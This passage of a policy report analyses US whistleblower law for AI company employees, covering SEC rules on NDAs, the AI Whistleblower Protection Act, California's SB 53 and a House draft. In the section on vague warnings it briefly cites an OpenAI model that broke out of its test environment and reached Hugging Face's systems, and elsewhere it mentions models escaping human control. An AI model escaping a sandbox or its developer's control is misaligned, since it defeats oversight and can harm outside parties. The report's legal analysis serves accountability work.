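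Officials at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, had encountered people who refused to talk to them because of an NDA, and others who first notified the company under investigation, which gave it time to prepare its answers. The GAO's findings show that the problem exists but not how large it is, because the GAO chose its interviewees for their experience and did not estimate how many reports NDAs prevent.

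Of the four agencies, only the SEC takes direct action against restrictive NDAs. The FTC has declared some of them unenforceable but cannot protect anyone from retaliation. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which handles many retaliation complaints, refuses to approve settlements that stop people from reporting to the government. Between 2011 and November 2024, the SEC brought 32 cases against companies and individuals who had impeded whistleblowers, including 11 in fiscal 2024, the most in any year.

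The SEC then nearly stopped bringing these cases. Its May 22, 2026, settlement with Foot Locker was the first since January 2025 and the first under Chairman Paul Atkins, according to Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026). The SEC has also brought fewer cases of other kinds under Atkins.

Foot Locker's agreements were milder than those OpenAI allegedly used. They expressly allowed departing employees to file charges with the SEC and take part in its investigations, but made them give up any whistleblower award. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026), about 148 people signed such agreements between 2020 and 2024, and the agency knew of nobody who had stayed silent as a result. Foot Locker had begun to remove the waiver before the SEC contacted it. The SEC still found a violation, so it continues to read the rule broadly under its new leadership,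 even though it now brings few cases.

Foot Locker paid $148,000, or $1,000 for each agreement. At that rate, a company would need more than 1,000 unlawful agreements for its penalty to exceed the $1 million threshold for an award. KBR and Monolith also paid far less than $1 million, although some financial firms, including J.P. Morgan, have paid more. Someone who reports only an unlawful contract will therefore usually receive no award, unless the SEC returns to larger fines.

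### When a safety problem deceives investors

An employee who wants to report a danger, and not just a contract, must connect it to securities law, usually by alleging that the company has misled investors about it. The misleading statement must be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important when deciding whether to invest. It must also be connected with the sale or purchase of securities, which include a private company's shares. To qualify for protection, the employee doesn't need proof, only a reasonable belief that the information relates to a possible violation.

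The SEC's case against Boeing shows how this can work. Two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people, as DW's *Boeing to pay $200 million over misleading info on 737 MAX* (2022) recounts. In September 2022, the SEC charged Boeing and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, over their public statements about the plane. After the first crash, both knew that a flight control function posed an ongoing safety issue, but they kept reassuring the public about the plane. Boeing paid $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million.

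According to a summary in an NYU database, the SEC's order accuses Boeing of failing to take reasonable care in statements it made in November 2018 and April 2019, a charge that does not require proof that the company meant to deceive anyone. If an insider's tip had led to the case, the award would have been between about $20 million and $60 million. But Boeing made both reassurances after people had died, and the settlement came almost four years after the first crash, too late to help the passengers.

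Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, told the SEC in 2021 that the company had misled investors, because its public statements about harm to users contradicted its internal research. Her documents drew worldwide attention and led to hearings in Congress, but the SEC has announced no case based on her complaints. One possible reason is that the harms she described fell mainly on users, whereas the defect in Boeing's plane also cost its shareholders a great deal. An employee at an AI lab could face the same difficulty when reporting a danger that threatens the public more than the company's profits.

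In July 2024, the Post reported employees' concerns that OpenAI had rushed safety tests of its GPT-4o model to meet a May release date. OpenAI denied cutting corners. Even if the employees were right, rushing the tests would not by itself break securities law. A complaint to the SEC would have to identify a statement OpenAI had made to investors, such as a promise to complete certain tests before every release. It would also need evidence that the statement was misleading and some reason to think that investors cared about it.

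In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the SEC's main rule against misleading statements. An omission violates the rule only if it makes the company's other statements misleading. Employees of a company that makes few promises about safety therefore have little to report to the SEC.

The SEC is interested in what companies claim about AI. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) notes that the agency created a unit in February 2025 to pursue fraud involving new technologies, and that SEC examiners check whether financial firms describe their use of AI accurately. By late March 2026, however, the SEC under Atkins had brought only one AI-related fraud case.

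### What a public share offering changes

Withholding information becomes riskier for a company that sells shares to the public, as Anthropic filed to do in 2026. The company must file a registration statement with the SEC describing its business and main risks. Once the statement takes effect, investors who buy the shares can sue if it contains a material falsehood or omits a material fact that the law required. After the offering, the company files regular reports, which an employee can compare with what she sees at work.

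Employees also gain protection under Sarbanes-Oxley once a company's registration takes effect. An engineer who tells only her manager that the company is deceiving shareholders about its safety tests would then have a remedy if it fired her for doing so. She would still have to reasonably believe that she was reporting fraud or a violation of SEC rules, and a sincere fear about the technology would not be enough. Registration changes little under Rule 21F-17 and Dodd-Frank, which already cover private companies.

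A company can satisfy securities law by disclosing a danger, even if it does nothing to reduce it. If it warns investors that its models may escape human control, an employee who reports the same danger cannot show that the company deceived investors about it.

The warning must not mislead investors, however. In 2019, Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had presented the misuse of user data as hypothetical when it knew misuse had already occurred. By the same reasoning, an AI company could mislead investors if it described a serious loss of control as hypothetical after seeing one in its own tests. An employee who knew about those tests would have a much stronger complaint than one who only disagreed with the company about the risk.

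The SEC's current leaders may not pursue such a complaint. Atkins has criticized large corporate fines as unfair to shareholders and has objected to cases over technical violations without "genuine harm", according to Cooley's *SEC Public Companies Enforcement* (2025). A false statement about safety could still count as the traditional fraud he wants to pursue, particularly if investors lost money. Debevoise notes that the time limit for fraud charges extends beyond the current administration, so a later SEC could take up a case this one ignores.

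## The 2025 bill and dangers that break no law

Senator Grassley's bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect some employees who report a danger even if their company has deceived nobody and broken no law. Grassley, a Republican, introduced it on May 15, 2025, with Democrat Chris Coons and four other senators from both parties. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu sponsored the House version, according to the Office of Senator Coons (2025).

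### What the bill protects

The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* forbids employers to punish current or former employees and independent contractors for certain reports. An employer is anyone in commerce who pays such a person for work, so the bill reaches a hospital that uses AI as well as a company that builds it. The reports can concern:

- a violation of any federal law or rule connected with developing, deploying or using AI;
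- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire AI technology at or beyond the state of the art.

The bill calls the first two "AI violations", but the second doesn't have to break any law, and neither does the third. An engineer could report that too many people can copy a leading model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), even if no rule limits access to them.

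The employee doesn't have to be right. Luskin describes the test as good faith in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, but the bill is slightly stricter and also requires the employee's belief to be reasonable.

She can report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General or Congress. She can also tell her supervisor, or a colleague who she reasonably believes has the authority to deal with the problem. The list does not include journalists or the public. Paul Somers lost in the Supreme Court because he had told only his managers. Under a rule that covers internal reports, he would not have needed to contact an agency first.

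An employee who suffers retaliation must first complain to the Labor Department. If the department has not issued a final decision after 180 days, and she did not cause the delay in bad faith, she can sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The bill's procedure comes from a law for aviation workers. The employee has to show that her report contributed to the punishment. To win, the employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

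The bill borrows its complaint procedure from the aviation law, which gives workers only 90 days to complain. The bill allows up to six years for a lawsuit, or three from learning the key facts, and Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, count this among its strengths. But only someone who has already complained to the Labor Department can sue. Unless Congress writes in a longer deadline, an employee who waits four months could lose both the complaint and the lawsuit.

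A whistleblower who wins her case gets her job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. No contract can waive these rights or force her into arbitration first.

| | SEC program | 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|
| What a person can report | Possible securities violations | Federal violations involving AI, poor responses to serious dangers, security lapses |
| Is an internal report enough for protection? | No | Yes |
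| First step after retaliation | Lawsuit in federal court | Complaint to the Labor Department |
| Back pay | Double, with interest | Double, with interest |
| Award | 10% to 30% of sanctions collected | None |
| Office for receiving reports | Yes | None |
| Anonymous reporting | Yes, through a lawyer | No procedure |
| Contracts that discourage reports | The SEC can fine the company | Cannot waive the employee's rights, but bring no fine |

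The bill would not create an office to receive reports. It would protect an employee who wrote to an agency, but no agency would have to read her letter or know what to do with it. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* recommends a hotline or a designated office, preferably one that already handles sensitive information about AI.

### An evaluator and a lawful release

Suppose that two weeks before a release, an evaluator at an AI company finds that users can coax the model into giving effective help with a biological weapon. The company plans to release the model anyway, and no rule forbids that. She tells a congressional committee, and the company fires her.

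Her protection depends on the second kind of AI violation. She must have reasonably believed that the model posed a substantial and specific danger and that the company had failed to respond to it appropriately.

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees, and courts have had decades to interpret it. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the Federal Circuit considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. The evaluator has a strong case on timing and seriousness. Likelihood is harder to show, because the harm depends on somebody misusing the model, and the company will call that speculative. Test records showing that the model corrected mistakes that would have stopped an amateur would help her a great deal. A sincere but general belief that such models are becoming too dangerous would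 probably not be enough.

Suppose the company had added a filter and run the tests again. It could argue that it had responded appropriately and that there was therefore no violation to report. Gitau and colleagues object that no other federal whistleblower law has such a condition and that the bill never defines it. In their view, even a cosmetic response could serve as a defense, and the employee would have to show both that there was a danger and that the response was inadequate.

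That overstates her burden somewhat, because the bill protects a reasonable belief. She would need only good grounds for thinking the filter inadequate, such as having got around it in an afternoon. But the company would still have a second point to contest, and she could not know in advance how a court would rule on it.

The condition could do more damage when an employee reports early. If the evaluator tells her manager on the day she finds the problem, the company arguably hasn't failed to respond, because it hasn't had time to. It could fire her that evening and say that she had reported a danger but not a violation. The bill might then fail to protect prompt internal warnings, which give a company the best chance of fixing a problem.

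Some limit is arguably justified, since almost anyone can point to dangers from AI in general. Illinois has a simpler limit tied to the employer, which LawAI describes as covering a good-faith report that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger, whatever the employer has done about the danger. Gitau and colleagues would delete the condition from the federal bill.

### Vague warnings and trade secrets

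The main argument for a broad standard is that nobody can write rules for every danger before someone notices it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who had foreseen this might have struggled to name a law that OpenAI was about to break.

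California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a narrower standard. It protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing serious safety risks. They can report violations of the act, or a specific and substantial danger that results from a "catastrophic risk". The act defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also occur in one of several listed ways, such as through expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

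The evaluator in the example would probably qualify in California, but a colleague in sales who saw the same results would not. The evaluator would not qualify either if the model gave expert help with conventional explosives, because the act's list of weapons omits them. The federal bill has no minimum number of victims and no list of weapons, so it could cover both cases.

A broad standard also gives employees room to present an ordinary disagreement as a danger. The harm from this is limited. A company may have to defend against some weak lawsuits, but the bill doesn't let an employee stop a release, and the company can still dismiss her for poor work. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the standard is neither new nor unusually generous. However, the existing cases concern government employees and often involve familiar hazards, such as too few police on a road, so they offer only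 limited guidance for judging what a model might help a stranger do.

Trade secrets are a stronger reason for caution. LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure would let a company obtain a rival's secrets by hiring the rival's staff, and that publishing details of a dangerous capability could help criminals reproduce it. The bill avoids most of these risks by protecting only reports made to the government or within the company. LawAI suggests that lawmakers could narrow this to reports made to one secure office.

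But existing trade secret law also puts the evaluator at risk. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, and her company has broken no law. The 2025 bill protects only "lawful" acts, so the company could argue that she lost her protection by breaking trade secret law when she sent her test results to Congress. She could leave out the technical details, but officials would then find her warning harder to check. Congress could solve the problem by extending the immunity to confidential reports of serious danger.

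### Paying for a warning when nobody has broken a law

Adding SEC-style awards to the bill would not help the evaluator, because those awards are a share of the sanctions a company pays, and a company that has broken no law pays none.

Even when a developer breaks the law, the formula can pay whistleblowers little. SB 53 lets California fine large developers up to $1 million per violation if they fail to publish required safety documents, mislead the public about catastrophic risk, fail to report serious incidents or break their own safety frameworks. The SEC's threshold is *more than* $1 million, so a single violation of SB 53 could never lead to an award under the same rules.

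Without the threshold, the largest possible award for one violation would be $300,000, which is 30% of California's maximum fine. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put the median total pay of Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, so the award would replace less than seven months' pay. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, risked nearly $2 million in equity, according to Sayidali and colleagues. California would have to impose the maximum fine about seven times for a whistleblower's share to match that amount.

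Awards fit some other AI-related offenses much better. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025, would pay people who report AI chip export violations 10% to 30% of the resulting fines. Smuggling chips is already illegal, and fines for export violations can reach twice the value of the transaction. An illegal sale worth $100 million could bring a fine of $200 million and an award of $20 million to $60 million. A warning about an unsafe model involves no transaction on which to base a fine.

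The government could instead pay a fixed sum for a warning that proves useful, whether or not anyone broke a law. Software companies similarly pay outsiders "bug bounties" for finding security flaws. These bounties work because the company can reproduce the flaw. Officials with access to the model could likewise repeat an evaluator's tests, but they could not easily verify a warning that managers were ignoring staff or that a model might become dangerous after further training. Fixed payments would also need a budget, and they could tempt people to exaggerate.

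A fund that covered lost income and legal costs would create less of that temptation, because an employee would not profit from raising an alarm. It would also address what an evaluator stands to lose. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that helped write the analysis by Gitau and colleagues, already offers private defense grants. A large award would do more to attract people who had no moral reason to speak up, but most of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied had a moral reason.

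### Equity, outside evaluators and secrecy agreements

The bill provides double back pay but does not say whether that includes equity, which makes up 44% to 57% of pay at Anthropic in the data that Gitau and colleagues cite. If back pay covers only salary, an engineer who earns $557,000 a year, half of it in equity, and is out of work for a year would get about $557,000 after doubling, the same amount she lost. If it includes equity, she would get about $1.1 million.

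Courts have not settled whether back pay includes equity, and some have treated the value of equity as speculative. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to state that it does. Sayidali and colleagues propose a sentence that would make taking back equity unlawful retaliation. An employee at a company like OpenAI may need both amendments, because the first would replace the equity she would have earned had she stayed and the second would protect the equity she has already earned.

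The bill also protects outside evaluators poorly. AI companies often let independent organizations test a model before its release, sometimes without paying them. If the evaluator in the example worked for such an organization, the bill would stop her own employer from firing her over the report, but it would not stop the AI company from cutting off her access, because that company does not pay her and so is not her employer. Losing access could end the organization's work, which gives its managers a reason to keep her quiet.

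Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to anyone a company has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. That would close much of the gap, but it would not cover researchers who test public models without an agreement. It might also make companies more reluctant to give outsiders access, unless the law required them to.

Under the bill, a company could not use a non-disclosure agreement to defeat an employee's claim, but it could still ask people to sign agreements that appear to forbid reports. Gitau and colleagues therefore propose a third change, a counterpart to Rule 21F-17 that would ban such agreements. SB 53 already bars AI developers from entering into contracts that prevent the disclosures it protects.

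A federal ban would need someone to enforce it. The bill relies on complaints from individual employees, and someone silenced by a contract is unlikely to file one. Gitau and colleagues also propose fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue, but as drafted these apply to violations of the bill's ban on retaliation, so Congress would have to extend them to unlawful contracts.

Their most ambitious proposal would protect some warnings to the public, for instance when official channels have failed or a serious danger is imminent. They acknowledge that this would be unprecedented in the United States. The proposal comes closest to what the signers of the June 2024 open letter wanted, but it brings back the worry that whistleblowers might publish dangerous details, which their exception for classified information would only partly address.

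### Progress in Congress

The bill went to the Senate committee responsible for labor (US Senate, *S. 1792*, 2025). Twenty-two organizations urged its chairman to support the bill (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). By mid-2026 the bill was still in committee, and only one of the committee's 23 members had co-sponsored it (Legisletter, *S. 1792*).

In June 2026, Grassley and Coons tried another route by filing nearly identical protections as an amendment, SA 6115, to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as a must-pass law. The amendment becomes part of the bill only if the Senate adopts it or negotiators put it in the final text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Congress was still working on the defense bill at the start of December, and that members of both parties were pushing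 to add stricter chip export controls to it.

A third version appeared on June 4, when Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act for comment (Office of Representative Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026)). Its whistleblower section copies most of the 2025 bill's procedure and remedies but defines an AI violation only as a violation of federal law. It drops the separate protection for reports of security lapses.

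It is unclear whether the Office of Representative Trahan's *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) covers lawful dangers. It also protects "any other lawful disclosure" under the statute for federal employees, which includes reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A court could read this as giving AI employees the danger standard without the troublesome condition about the company's response, or it could decide that the reference adds nothing for people who don't work for the government. The sponsors' summary supports the narrower reading, because it mentions only reports of "a violation of federal AI law" (Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*).

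However, the draft would make more conduct illegal by requiring large developers to follow a published safety framework and hire licensed auditors. If the evaluator's company released the model in breach of its framework, she could report a federal violation without relying on the danger standard. The draft offers no awards, but its fines could support sizable ones. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, and under the audit rules each day counts separately, so a 30-day breach could cost $30 million. A 10% to 30% share of that would be $3 million to $9 million.

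The draft could reduce protection for employees in California. For three years, it would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, which could include parts of SB 53. California's general whistleblower law would still apply, but it protects only reports of legal violations. If the draft overrode SB 53's whistleblower protection and a court read the federal section narrowly, the evaluator would have less protection than she has now.

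In June, many observers thought the draft unlikely to pass (ArentFox Schiff, *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*). In July, House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill that adopts the draft's audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia (2026), *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

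Grassley's bill will expire if it does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so he would then have to reintroduce it as a member of the minority.
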